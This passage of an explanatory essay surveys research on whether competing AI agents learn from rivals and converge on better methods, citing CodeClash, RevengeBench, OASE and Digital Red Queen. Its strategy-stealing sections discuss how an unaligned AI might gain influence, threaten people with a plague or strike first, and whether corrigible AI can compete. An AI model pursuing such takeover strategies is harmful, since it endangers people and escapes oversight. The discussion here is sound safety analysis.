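- **Grounds for edits.** For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, more than 65% of rounds had edits with no basis in anything the model had seen in the logs or in its own tests. For o3 the share was almost 80%.
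- **Tests.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about one round in five.
- **Explanations of defeat.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in more than 17% of rounds overall, and in 46% of rounds of BattleSnake, a game in which snakes compete to survive on a grid.

Models often read the first few lines of one log and inferred the cause of a defeat that happened much later in the game. Three of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-5's between 88% and 94% of the time, depending on the question.

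A model could rank well despite these failures. o3 had the weakest grounds for its edits and rarely tested them, yet it came third of the eight. A model can be a strong programmer without learning much from results, so a rival that copied o3's latest edit because o3 was winning might copy something that made no difference.

The models made more visible progress against opponents that did not change. In a separate test, each model started with the weakest of a set of programs written by people and tried to beat the others in order of strength, revising its program as it went. In the best of five attempts, GPT-5 mini reached the 57th of 58 programs in one game and the 260th of 264 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the 43rd and the 205th. These results fit the idea that learning is harder when rivals keep changing, but they don't prove it, because opponents that get stronger one step at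 a time may also be easier to learn from.

More rivals can also make it harder to know whom to learn from. In Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, the winner changed from one round to the next 18% of the time when two models played and 48% of the time when six did.

### When agents can read the opponent's code

In one variant of *CodeClash*, each model received its opponent's program from the previous round before editing its own. Three models took part, and each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds. *CodeClash* calls the game Core War in one place and Halite, a contest for territory, in another, but the models' standings fit Halite.

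| Model | Rounds in which it looked | Win rate, code hidden | Win rate, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 28.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 66.8% | 74.6% |

The model that looked at its opponents' code least had the largest gain in win rate, but looking may still have helped. Each win for one model is a loss for another, so the three win rates must add up to about 150% whatever the models learn. If all three had improved equally by reading one another's code, none of their win rates would have changed. GPT-5 was also already ahead and had the least to learn from its opponents.

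The changes could also be due to chance. Each model played 300 rounds, but rounds in the same tournament tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, each model would have only 20 independent results, and the standard error of GPT-5's win rate would be about 10 points, more than the 7.8 points it gained.

The variant shows that a model may have access to a rival's winning program and seldom open it. Frequent reading does not guarantee an advantage either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in nearly every round and did not pull ahead. A model could read its opponent's program to find a weakness, borrow one idea or adopt the whole method. *CodeClash* does not report how often the models did each, or whether their programs became more like their opponents'.

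*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave agents even more help. Between rounds of games such as chess, bridge and poker, every agent received the logs, all its rivals' programs and a ranking, so it didn't have to work out which rival was doing best. Agents still struggled to learn from their rivals' programs and their own results at the same time. The agents that started out best didn't always improve the most.

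Fu and colleagues avoided one problem with win rates by testing each version of an agent's program against every version that any agent wrote in any round. If an agent improved as fast as its rivals, its win rate in an ordinary tournament would not rise, but its later versions would score higher than its earlier ones on this measure.

### Models of 2026

The eight models in the main *CodeClash* tournaments were all from 2025, so its rates of untested and ungrounded edits may be out of date. Newer models have taken a related test that uses programs from those tournaments. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to reconstruct 75 hidden programs from how they played. In each of five rounds, a model watched the hidden program play against 20 opponents, and could also write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing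 moves. It then submitted a program meant to make the same choices as the hidden one.

Each model was scored on how much it closed the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one. Scores ranged from 34% to 72%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored highest, so the newer models did no better overall. GPT-5.5 reproduced up to seven of the 75 programs almost perfectly.

A close reconstruction can still miss whatever makes a program win. Two poker programs might play 95% of hands identically and differ in earnings only because of the other 5%. An agent that has reconstructed most of a rival's behaviour may therefore still face the credit-assignment problem. However, among the strong programs that Rahmani and colleagues selected, a hidden program's playing strength had almost no correlation with how hard it was to reconstruct.

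Designing experiments helped GPT-5 little and DeepSeek v4 Pro somewhat more. On a scale where 0 means identical choices, GPT-5 ended at an average distance of 0.15 from the hidden programs when it could write its own opponents and 0.16 when it could only watch. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the distances were 0.20 and 0.26. Models that had a reconstructed program also wrote better programs for beating the original, and weaker models benefited most. However, the models only had to counter a rival and did not have to judge whether its method was worth adopting.

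In a small study, *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) used *CodeClash* to see what a weak model could learn from the records of stronger ones. Zhang first trained a small open model on unedited records of two other models playing BattleSnake. The results were unstable. The version trained on records of Qwen3 Coder Plus lost to the untrained model by four rounds to one, not counting rounds in which a program failed to run.

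Zhang then trained models on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten so that each step stated the agent's observation, its reason for acting and its action. The best of these models beat the untrained model by nine rounds to three and Qwen3 Coder Plus by twelve to none, but lost all 15 rounds against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stating the reason for each step may have made it easier to tell which actions mattered. But the teacher had changed as well as the format, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The nine-to-three score is also weak evidence, since two equal models would produce a result at least that uneven about 15% of the time even if the rounds were independent.

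None of this shows how often 2026 frontier models base their edits on evidence when they compete. *RevengeBench* does suggest that they can often work out much of what a rival is doing, so a failure to learn from the rival can't always be explained by not knowing its method.

### Testing a revision against saved opponents

Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games against a rival and then revises its method. The revision would raise its win rate to 55% if the rival stayed the same, but the rival revises its own method at the same time, which lowers the agent's win rate by 8 points. The agent now wins 47% of its games and concludes that its revision did harm. If it had saved the rival's earlier version, it could have played both its old method and its new one against that version and seen the improvement.

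Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, built a procedure on this idea and called it OASE. Each of four agents has a short list of written strategies, which a language model follows when it acts. The agents compete over 15 generations. In each generation, OASE does the following for every agent:

1. It takes the saved strategies of all the agents from up to eight recent generations, and holds this collection fixed.
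2. It asks a language model to propose four revisions of the agent's strategies.
3. It plays each revision and the current version against the same saved opponents under the same conditions. In an auction, for example, both versions face identical valuations. It repeats this 64 times with different opponents and conditions.
4. It averages the differences in payoff, and rejects any revision whose average gain is below 0.005.
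5. If several revisions pass, it ranks them by their gain and by how much their wording differs from the other agents' strategies, and adopts the highest-ranked one. If none passes, the agent keeps its current version.

Once OASE has made a decision for every agent, all the changes take effect together, and it saves the new strategies for later comparisons.

Playing both versions under the same conditions removes much of the luck from the comparison, since both get the same valuations. In the auction, this pairing halved the variance of the estimated gain, so an agent would need only about half as many games for the same precision.

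Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a simpler procedure in which agents revised their strategies after reading what had happened, without testing the revisions. Across the four agents, OASE accepted fewer than one revision per generation, while the simpler procedure accepted about four. In the auction, where the equilibrium is to bid 75% of the item's value to the bidder, the final distance from equilibrium was 0.057 with OASE and 0.133 with the simpler procedure. In a Cournot market, the distances were 0.065 and 0.077. These are averages over 20 runs.

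The results fit the view that agents do better when they ignore unsupported changes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of rejecting revisions. The standard for accepting a revision was also low. In the auction, the reported variance implies a standard error of about 0.024 for the estimated gain, nearly five times the required gain of 0.005. A revision with no real benefit would therefore pass about 42% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter test that accounts for this uncertainty, but they did not use it by default.

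An agent could use the same procedure to judge a rival's method by treating it as a proposed revision of its own. It would need a runnable copy of the method and saved versions of its opponents. OASE had both because the researchers controlled all the agents. A business competing with another usually has neither, and would have to test its changes against reconstructions like those in *RevengeBench*. Tests against old opponents can also mislead. If methods beat each other in a circle, a revision may do well against every saved rival and lose to the current one. A study of whether agents converge would also need a different ranking rule, because OASE favours revisions that differ from the other agents' strategies.

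### An experiment that would settle it

None of these contests measured how often an agent recognises and adopts a better method that it can see. An experimenter could do so as follows:

1. Choose two programs, A and B, and play each of them thousands of times against the same opponents, to establish that B is better by a known margin.
2. Give A to the agent and B to its rival, and keep the rival's program fixed.
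3. Vary what the agent can see. Some agents see only who won, others see B's moves, others can read and run B's code, and others also learn the results of the initial test.
4. Run control tournaments in which the rival's program differs from A but is no better.
5. Count how many agents switch within a set number of rounds. To detect partial copying, compare the agent's choices with B's in the same situations, as *RevengeBench* does.

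The controls matter because some agents will switch regardless of the evidence. If 30% of agents switched to B and 10% switched to an equally good program, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 62 independent tournaments of each kind. Rounds within a tournament are not independent, so fifteen rounds would not count as fifteen results.

If agents that can run B's code adopt it only when they also learn the test results, then their main difficulty is recognising that B is better. If they keep A even after learning the results, something else is stopping them from switching. Repeating the experiment with a rival that revises its own program would show how much harder it is to recognise the better method when that method keeps changing.

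## Whether a rival can copy the better method, and whether it would

An agent that knows its rival's method is better may still be unable or unwilling to use it. Writers on AI safety have discussed both problems in connection with the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano put forward in September 2019. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. An AI is unaligned if it pursues goals that people do not share. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

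### A symmetry argument

The name "strategy stealing" comes from a proof about two-player games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a mark anywhere, act as if they were moving second, and win with the same strategy. Both players can't win, so no such strategy exists. The proof requires both players to have the same options, but neither has to watch or copy the other.

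Christiano applied the idea to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He hoped that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go, in expectation, to things that humans like. Jessica Taylor had already proved a result of this kind in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In her model, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. With 100 players, one of them the AI, the argument runs as follows:

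1. The 99 human players act as 99 separate groups, each the same size as the AI.
2. Each group chooses its action independently, by the same rule as the AI.
3. Because the rules treat all players alike, each group expects the same share as the AI.
4. A hundred equal shares make up the whole, so the AI expects 1% and the humans expect 99%.

The guarantee is weaker when the coalition's size is not a multiple of its rival's. A coalition with 65% of the players can form only one group as large as a rival with 35%, with 30% left over, so the theorem guarantees the coalition only half of the total. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half.

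Step 2 requires the humans to know the AI's rule. Taylor also warned that repeating a rival's moves would not be enough, because the best action depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. The agent would have to copy the rival's way of turning circumstances into a plan, and she left open how it could do so.

A minority cannot rely on the same argument. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number share a prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, the other 49 will guess it only 1% of the time. The 49 may understand the majority's method perfectly and be able to carry it out, but the method does not work for a group of their size.

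Christiano found the assumption most plausible for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and deposit the money in a different account. He claimed only that people have some option as good as the unaligned AI's, not that imitating it would be wise. He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to act on. The 23 forum readers whose poll answers appear with the post were more doubtful. They gave this conclusion a median probability of 28%, and only four put it above 50%.

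### Christiano's list of failures

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. People may learn to build very capable AI without learning to make it pursue their goals. He considered this the most important failure.
2. Each generation may want different things from the last, so people cannot easily act on today's values over the long run. He worried much less about this.
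3. Companies and bureaucracies may also be easier to build for some goals than for others, such as goals that are easy to measure.
4. People need a habitable environment. An AI that does not care whether they survive can threaten them with a plague.
5. If an AI does whatever a particular person wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what that person wants.
6. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, and simple ideologies may have an advantage over subtle ones.
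7. A group with 1% of the resources may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half.
8. An agent that does not mind if the world ends can take productive risks that others avoid.
9. Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to agree on a compromise and work together.
10. Many civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, which could change what the best strategy is. He saw no obvious way for this to break the assumption.
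11. People also care about things other than long-term influence. If the AI spends everything on influence and people spend a tenth, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9% and ends up with about 9% of the total.

In several of these cases, people could do what the AI does by saving more, taking bigger risks or making threats of their own, but they would lose something they value. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden traced several of the other cases to the fact that some goals are easier to check or simpler to state, which makes it easier to build AIs and institutions and to form coalitions.

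Some of the failures have remedies. For example, if 99 groups of people cannot agree on how to pool their resources, they can hold a lottery for all the resources. Each group keeps the same expected influence, and the winner can act as efficiently as a single agent. Christiano also pointed out that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it.

### Secrecy and skill

An agent that wants to copy a method needs to know what the method is and be able to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post, illustrates both requirements with a hedge fund that accidentally gives a tenth of its money to a competitor. The fund could divide the rest into nine smaller funds and have each do what the competitor does. But the competitor may hide its trades, or its profits may come from a machine-learning model that the fund doesn't have the engineers to build.

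The less skilled a fund is, the more it needs to know about a competitor's method to match it. A fund without engineers could copy its competitor if it had the complete training code and the same data. A very capable fund might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible, because it could find an equally good method itself.

Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people might be unable to observe or understand an unaligned AI's long-term plan. Christiano replied that he imagined an aligned AI finding the strategy by the same procedure the unaligned AI had used, not by watching and copying. If the two are equally good at searching, the aligned AI can find the method even if the unaligned AI keeps it secret, though it may find it later.

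Rivals that are slow to copy a better method can fall far behind when growth compounds. Suppose an AI starts with 1% of the world's wealth and triples its wealth every year, while everyone else doubles theirs. After some years the others match its method, and everyone then grows at the same rate.

| Years before the others match the method | AI's final share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
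| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |

Each year of delay multiplies the AI's odds by 1.5, and the others do not win back what they have lost. The two bidders face a milder version of the problem. Their businesses might start equal and then grow by 8% a round with method A and 10% with method B. If the agent using A switches to B after ten rounds, its market share stays at about 45% from then on.

### Moves that leave no time to copy

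Some methods benefit only the first agent that uses them. Suppose one bidder signs every client to a ten-year exclusive contract. Its rival can see how it did this, but copying it is now useless because there are no clients left. The strategy-stealing assumption still held, since the rival could easily have done the same thing beforehand.

A violent first strike is the extreme case. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources could kill nearly everyone at once, almost nobody would be left to respond. People could in principle attack first, but they would have to know that the AI existed and what it intended, and a small rival has good reason to hide. They also could not use all of the AI's weapons, because a plague that kills people would not harm a machine.

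The 99% would therefore have to protect themselves in advance, by limiting the damage any single strike could do or by finding such an AI before it was ready. If they can do neither, the original division of resources is a poor guide to who wins.

### Methods whose parts work only together

A method may be hard to copy even when rivals can see it. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, modelled firms whose strategies consist of many interacting elements. He left out patents, scarce resources and retaliation so that any difficulty in copying would come only from complexity.

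An agent that cannot copy a whole method may try to reach it one change at a time. Suppose an agent using method A needs two changes to reach method B, preparing its bids from templates and having a program check the finished work. Both changes together raise its earnings from 8 to 10 per job, but either one alone lowers them to 6. If the agent tries the templates first, its earnings fall and it goes back to A. It is stuck on what Rivkin calls a local peak, a method that no single change can improve, even though B would earn more.

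Twenty yes-or-no choices give over a million combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. Rivkin showed that finding the best combination is intractable in the same sense as NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. A would-be imitator has to rely on rules of thumb or learn from the successful firm.

When the elements of a method depend on each other, small copying errors can eliminate much of its advantage. Suppose an imitator has a 95% chance of copying each of 20 elements correctly. If the elements contribute separately, it gains 95% of the advantage on average. If all 20 must be right, it gains the advantage only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Rivkin used this sensitivity to small errors to explain why some firms keep their lead after competitors have adopted many of the critical ingredients of their success.

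A firm that wants to repeat its own strategy in a new place has a similar problem but usually has better information. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, found that this matters most for moderately complex strategies. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the original firm copies each element correctly 99% of the time and a rival does so 95% of the time, and that every element must be right:

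| Number of elements | Original firm succeeds | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost never |

When a method has only one element, the firm that developed it can nearly always reproduce it in a new branch, and rivals can nearly always imitate it. With 500 elements, both nearly always fail. In between, the original firm can open new branches much faster than rivals can imitate them. A method in this middle range would spread mainly by selection, because its first user grows while the others are still trying to copy it.

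Software agents have an important advantage over firms in copying a rival's method, because duplicating a file introduces no errors. An agent that obtains the complete program and can run it has the whole method, however complicated. Copying is harder when the agent sees only the program's behaviour, or wants to fit one part of the program into a differently built agent. It is also harder when an agent reads its rival's code and then writes its own, as the models in one variant of *CodeClash* could do.

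### An AI that defers to people

Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano was that a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, may be unable to compete because it does what people want. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a good strategy. An unaligned AI could use that strategy without waiting for a user to understand it.

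He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person knows that the opponent is gaining better positions, but this does not help them find good moves. They can keep up only by handing every decision to their own AI that aims directly at winning, and then they no longer control how the game is played.

Christiano replied that he had a broader preference in mind. The user would ask the AI to make money and keep them in control of any company it starts and the profits, or to acquire influence they could use as they wished. They would not ask it to start a car company because such companies are said to be profitable. An AI with the broader instruction can use strategies its user would never have thought of. If the user expects the resources other agents are gathering to prove more useful, the AI serves the user better by gathering those too.

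Wei Dai was not satisfied. He said Christiano's earlier writings had described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a particular bug. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI was safe, and on broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano answered that those designs were steps in training, not the AI that people would finally use. He also said that by "preferences" he meant what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say now.

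The reply shows how an obedient AI could be competitive, but it makes people more dependent on the AI's judgement. If the bidder's owner chose to approve each change of method, they would reject good methods they did not understand. The owner could instead tell the agent to earn as much as it can without breaking any contracts, but would then have to trust it to understand and respect that limit. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, and that the main way the plan could fail was if it was not.

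### When a rival would rather not

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set these problems of control aside and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if people could make AI pursue whatever they value.

Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of harm from competition. In an arms race, both countries build large arsenals although both would prefer small ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and since everyone loses, everyone has a reason to support an agreement that ends it. He was fairly hopeful that better technology would make such agreements easier to keep.

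Competition can also favour some values over others when no agreement would suit everybody. Carlsmith began with a contest between an AI that wants only to make paperclips, a stock example of an unaligned AI, and a utilitarian, who wants to create as much happiness as possible. They gather the same resources in the same ways and differ only in what they finally do with them. Neither wants to waste resources, so they could agree to avoid a destructive race.

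"Locusts" are agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. When they reach a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A utilitarian could do the same, but it would destroy the resources it came for. It also can't make a deal with the locusts to stop the burning, because burning resources is what they want. A rival with other values can therefore see the better method for expanding and easily copy it, but still has good reason not to.

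How much time the locusts gain depends on physics. If the slower party travels at 90% of the speed of light, locusts that travel 1% faster reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 11 million years sooner. If both can get very close to the speed of light using few resources, burning more saves the locusts almost no time.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that conflict in space would favour defence, because distances are so great that whoever reached resources first could protect them unless an attacker used far more resources than the defender. On this view, unrestrained competition with locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value in expectation. But if a galaxy is easy to hold, it matters more who arrives first, and locusts are good at that. Two other doubts raised in the same discussion were that the most efficient structures in space might be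 easy targets, and that a small group might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached.

Carlsmith admitted that the example was slightly unfair, since he could pick whichever value system would cause the most trouble. Such a system may never arise. But more familiar differences in values could have the same effect on a smaller scale. An agent that will not lie or steal has the disadvantage that Hendrycks described, and an agent that stops to consider whether its strategy causes suffering may lose time to one that does not.

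Another commenter on the talk thought that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they use "values" to mean two things: the goals an agent pursues, or the ways of living by which it survives, as in the values of a traditional culture. An agent can switch to a better method and keep its goals, but if its values include ways of acting, copying a rival's method may mean giving up some of the values it was trying to protect.

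### Keeping a constraint under competition

An agent that refuses a profitable method on principle must accept a smaller share, abandon the principle, or try to stop everyone else from using the method.

If a bidder could earn an extra 2 per job by misusing client data, and clients detect misuse in one job out of ten and can impose a fine, any fine above 20 makes misuse unprofitable on average. Bidders that honour their contracts are then no longer at a disadvantage. This requires somebody who can fine every bidder. Carlsmith thought the best futures would need some control of this kind, at least over locust-like values, but the prospect frightened him. A body strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could also become tyrannical or stop all progress.

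Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently loosened a constraint it had placed on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

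The change shows that competition can affect what a company is willing to do, even if its ability and information stay the same. It is less clear which of Carlsmith's two problems the change illustrates. If the other developers would also prefer to pause as long as everyone did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a verifiable agreement would help them all. If one of them would carry on regardless, no voluntary agreement will remove the pressure on the rest. The case also doesn't show a company adopting a more efficient method, unless one measures efficiency by speed of development and ignores whatever protection the pledge provided.

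### How long rivals take to catch up

Large differences in productivity are normal among firms. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reviewed studies of plants that make similar products. In a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio was more than five to one.

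These differences also last. Syverson reported that between 60% and 80% of a plant's productivity advantage typically remains a year later. At those rates, half of it disappears in 1.4 to 3.1 years. Some of that decline probably reflects temporary luck, so the part that comes from better methods may last longer. New differences also keep appearing, so the industry as a whole need not become more uniform.

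Measured productivity can differ for reasons other than method, such as the prices a plant can charge. An experiment can isolate the effect of method. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants without it. The practices the consultants introduced raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Within three years, the firms that received the help had also opened more plants.

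Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because limits on managers' time kept the better firms from expanding. Learning, imitation and selection had all failed to spread a profitable method that the firms were able and willing to use once somebody showed them how.

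AI developers seem to catch up faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's servers. But the estimate compares what the models can do, not how their developers achieved it. A developer may reach the same level by copying a method, discovering it independently, or using a different method with more computing power. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly rivals match methods than of how quickly they match results.

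Short delays can still add up. In the earlier example of an AI that triples its wealth while others double theirs, one four-month delay raises its share from 1% to only 1.1%. But if it finds a new method every year for ten years, and each gives it the same advantage for four months before the others catch up, its share rises to 3.8%.

### Timing disclosed and undisclosed methods

A researcher could directly test what prevents copying by comparing how long rivals take to match disclosed methods with how long they take to match secret ones. For each method, the researcher would record when an agent or company first used it, when the details became public, when a rival first got equally good results, and whether the rival was then using the same method. The researcher must also count methods that remain unmatched when the study ends, because leaving them out would make rivals look faster than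 they are.

Records from industry would not be enough to show whether disclosing a method makes it spread faster. A company may publish a method because rivals could easily copy it anyway, or because it has already found something better, and keep its most valuable methods secret. Disclosed methods might then spread faster even if disclosure had no effect.

With software agents, an experimenter can avoid this by adapting the earlier test of whether agents recognise a better method. The experimenter would tell every rival how much better the method is, then randomly assign each one to receive a full description of it, a ready-to-run copy of the program, or nothing more. If disclosure doubles the rate at which rivals match a method, detecting this with 80% power at the 5% level requires about 65 successful matches across the two groups being compared.

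If rivals match a method soon after receiving the description but take much longer without it, secrecy was the main obstacle. If the description helps little but the working program helps a lot, they lacked the skill to implement the method. Rivals that have the program, know that it earns more and still do not use it are probably unwilling. To check, the experimenter could repeat the trial with a method that earns just as much but does not require the agent to break a rule or give up anything else it values.

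## Whether similar behaviour among AI agents shows that the better method won

Suppose ten rival bidders all use method B. They may have adopted it through learning, imitation or selection, because it earns more than method A. But they may also be copies of one language model, or different models that learned from similar text, so that B is the first method any of them tries. Or they may all have the same price data and software, which make B the easiest method to build. Only the first explanation supports the claim that rivals converge on the better method.

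How strongly the bidders' agreement favours a method depends on why they agree. Suppose each bidder has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two methods. If the ten bidders choose independently, they are about 58 times as likely to agree on the better method as on the worse one, because (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ is about 58. If they are copies that always choose alike, they are only 1.5 times as likely to do so, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single bidder's choice.

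### Alike without seeing one another

Agents that never meet can't imitate one another, so if they become alike, there must be another cause. The most detailed example is *Digital Red Queen*, in which a language model evolved programs for Core War. The programs share one memory, so they can disable one another by overwriting instructions. Each run began with one program written by a person and continued as follows:

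1. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, changes existing programs to try to improve them.
2. Each new candidate fights the champions of earlier rounds. At every moment the surviving programs share a fixed reward, so a program gains both by lasting longer and by eliminating others.
3. The procedure sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. It then picks programs at random from this collection for the model to change again.
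4. After many such changes, the best candidate becomes the round's champion. It stays fixed from then on, and later candidates have to fight it.

Step 3 keeps some weak programs because they may lead to strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best candidate, the programs performed worse, especially in later rounds.

Each of the 96 runs started from a different program. For comparison, each champion fought 317 unseen programs written by people. Over the rounds, the champions defeated or tied a growing share of these opponents. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, although the runs had no contact with one another.

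Within each run, the champions changed less and less from one round to the next. This is partly due to the design, since adding a tenth opponent changes the contest less than adding a second. The runs also grew more alike, which the design doesn't explain in the same way and which Kumar and colleagues had largely not expected.

Kumar and colleagues measured the variety of the code using text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. By this measure, the variety stayed about the same. The embeddings reflected some of what makes a program good, because they explained 44% of the variation in how many human-written programs a champion could defeat or tie with.

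These programs became both more alike and better, so they are stronger evidence for the claim than agents that only became alike. Programs that started many processes tended to do best, plausibly because an opponent has to stop every process to win. Programs evolved against a single opponent defeated or tied with only 27.9% of human-written programs on average. One champion from the longer runs defeated or tied with 84.5%, though Kumar and colleagues picked it out as a strong example.

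They also warned that the pressure to converge is weak. It shows up only as a statistical tendency across many runs, not in every run. The similarity grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it would take another 90 rounds to match the progress of the first ten, and 900 more to match it again.

The measure of behaviour also can't distinguish between methods that produce the same scores. It records a program's score against each opponent, which depends on how long the program and the opponent each survive. Two programs that eliminated every opponent equally quickly would have identical records, even if one copied itself and the other bombarded the memory. Two programs that beat the same opponent also both score in the upper half of the range against it, so some of the increase in similarity may be due to programs getting stronger.

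Every run also used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same instructions. The model may tend to make certain changes, and thousands of them could lead all the programs to behave alike, whether or not that behaviour was the best. The code stayed varied, which counts against this explanation, since a model's tendencies should show in the code it writes. But only runs with other models could rule it out. Kumar and colleagues found in early tests that larger models did not perform significantly better, but that result doesn't show whether those models would have produced the same kind of champion.

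How much the champions settled down also depended on which opponents they had to beat. Cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors were common when candidates faced only the previous champion, and 77% less frequent when they faced up to ten previous champions. A method that works only against the latest rival is less useful if older rivals are still in the contest. In most real competition, old methods disappear when their users give them up, so cycles may be more common than they were in the version with up to ten opponents. In both versions, though, the champions became better against unseen programs.

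Trading agents also became similar without seeing one another. Shi and Hollifield (2025), in *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, had five copies of GPT-4o mini trade stocks using data from January 2024 to September 2025. Each agent wrote a formula for choosing stocks from past prices and trading volumes, and revised it every month after learning its own results. Capital then moved towards the agents with higher returns.

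Shi and Hollifield compared five arrangements. Agents worked in isolation, saw a monthly ranking, or held discussions that were cooperative, cooperative with a ranking, or competitive. In the competitive discussions, they also saw the formulas of the three leading agents. Each arrangement ran 30 times on each of three sets of ten stocks, for 450 experiments.

Shi and Hollifield measured similarity by the average correlation between the agents' daily allocations of money. Among isolated agents trading technology stocks, this correlation rose from 0.185 in the first month to 0.870 in the last. Among agents in competitive discussions, it ended at 0.859. In the other two sets of stocks, it ended between 0.74 and 0.81 under every arrangement. Seeing rivals' rankings or formulas made almost no difference to how similar the agents became.

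Shi and Hollifield attribute this to three things the agents shared: identical data, the same library of mathematical functions, and a system that rewarded similar signals with more capital. But all three were present in every arrangement, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The agents also shared a model and a prompt with the same five example formulas. The shared model cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents already had it in the first month, when their allocations had little in common.

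Becoming alike also did not lead every group to equally good results. Agents that held cooperative discussions performed 24.6% better than isolated ones with a mixed set of large companies, and agents in competitive discussions performed 18.2% better than isolated ones with technology stocks. If the isolated agents had converged on the best method available, discussion could only have helped other agents reach it sooner. Shi and Hollifield reported how alike the agents were only for the first and last months, which is too little to tell whether that happened.

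The agents traded at historical prices, which their orders could not change, so a formula's performance did not depend on how many agents used it. In a real market, a good formula could lose its advantage as more agents adopted it.

### Changing what counts as better

Giving agents a different goal should change their method if they chose it to serve the goal, but not if they chose it from habit. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) comes close to testing this.

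Gallego used a game called Cleanup, in which ten players share a river and an orchard. A player gains 1 point for each apple it collects, but apples stop growing when the river is too dirty. A player who cleans the river loses 1 point, but all ten benefit. One model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a program that controlled all ten players. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and software tools, keeping only the changes that improved the score.

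In four runs the score was the players' total return, and in four others it was the return of the worst-off player. All eight runs added a tool for counting waste in the river. Beyond that, the solutions depended on the goal:

- When the goal was the highest total, the researcher model assigned some players to clean permanently.
- When the goal was to help the worst-off player, all four runs added a way to share the cleaning. In three, the players took turns according to a timetable. In the fourth, they all switched between cleaning and collecting apples together, depending on how dirty the river was.

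None of the runs that maximised the total added a mechanism for fairness. The four runs that did add one were exactly the four that needed it. If the goal had made no difference, the chance of that match would have been only 1 in 70.

The researcher model's system prompt was the same for both goals and did not mention taking turns. Its training and tools can't explain why the solutions differed. But they may explain why runs with the same goal were so similar. Taking turns is a familiar way to share an unpleasant job, and a model could easily have learned it from human writing. Gallego considers testing with other researcher models the most important next step.

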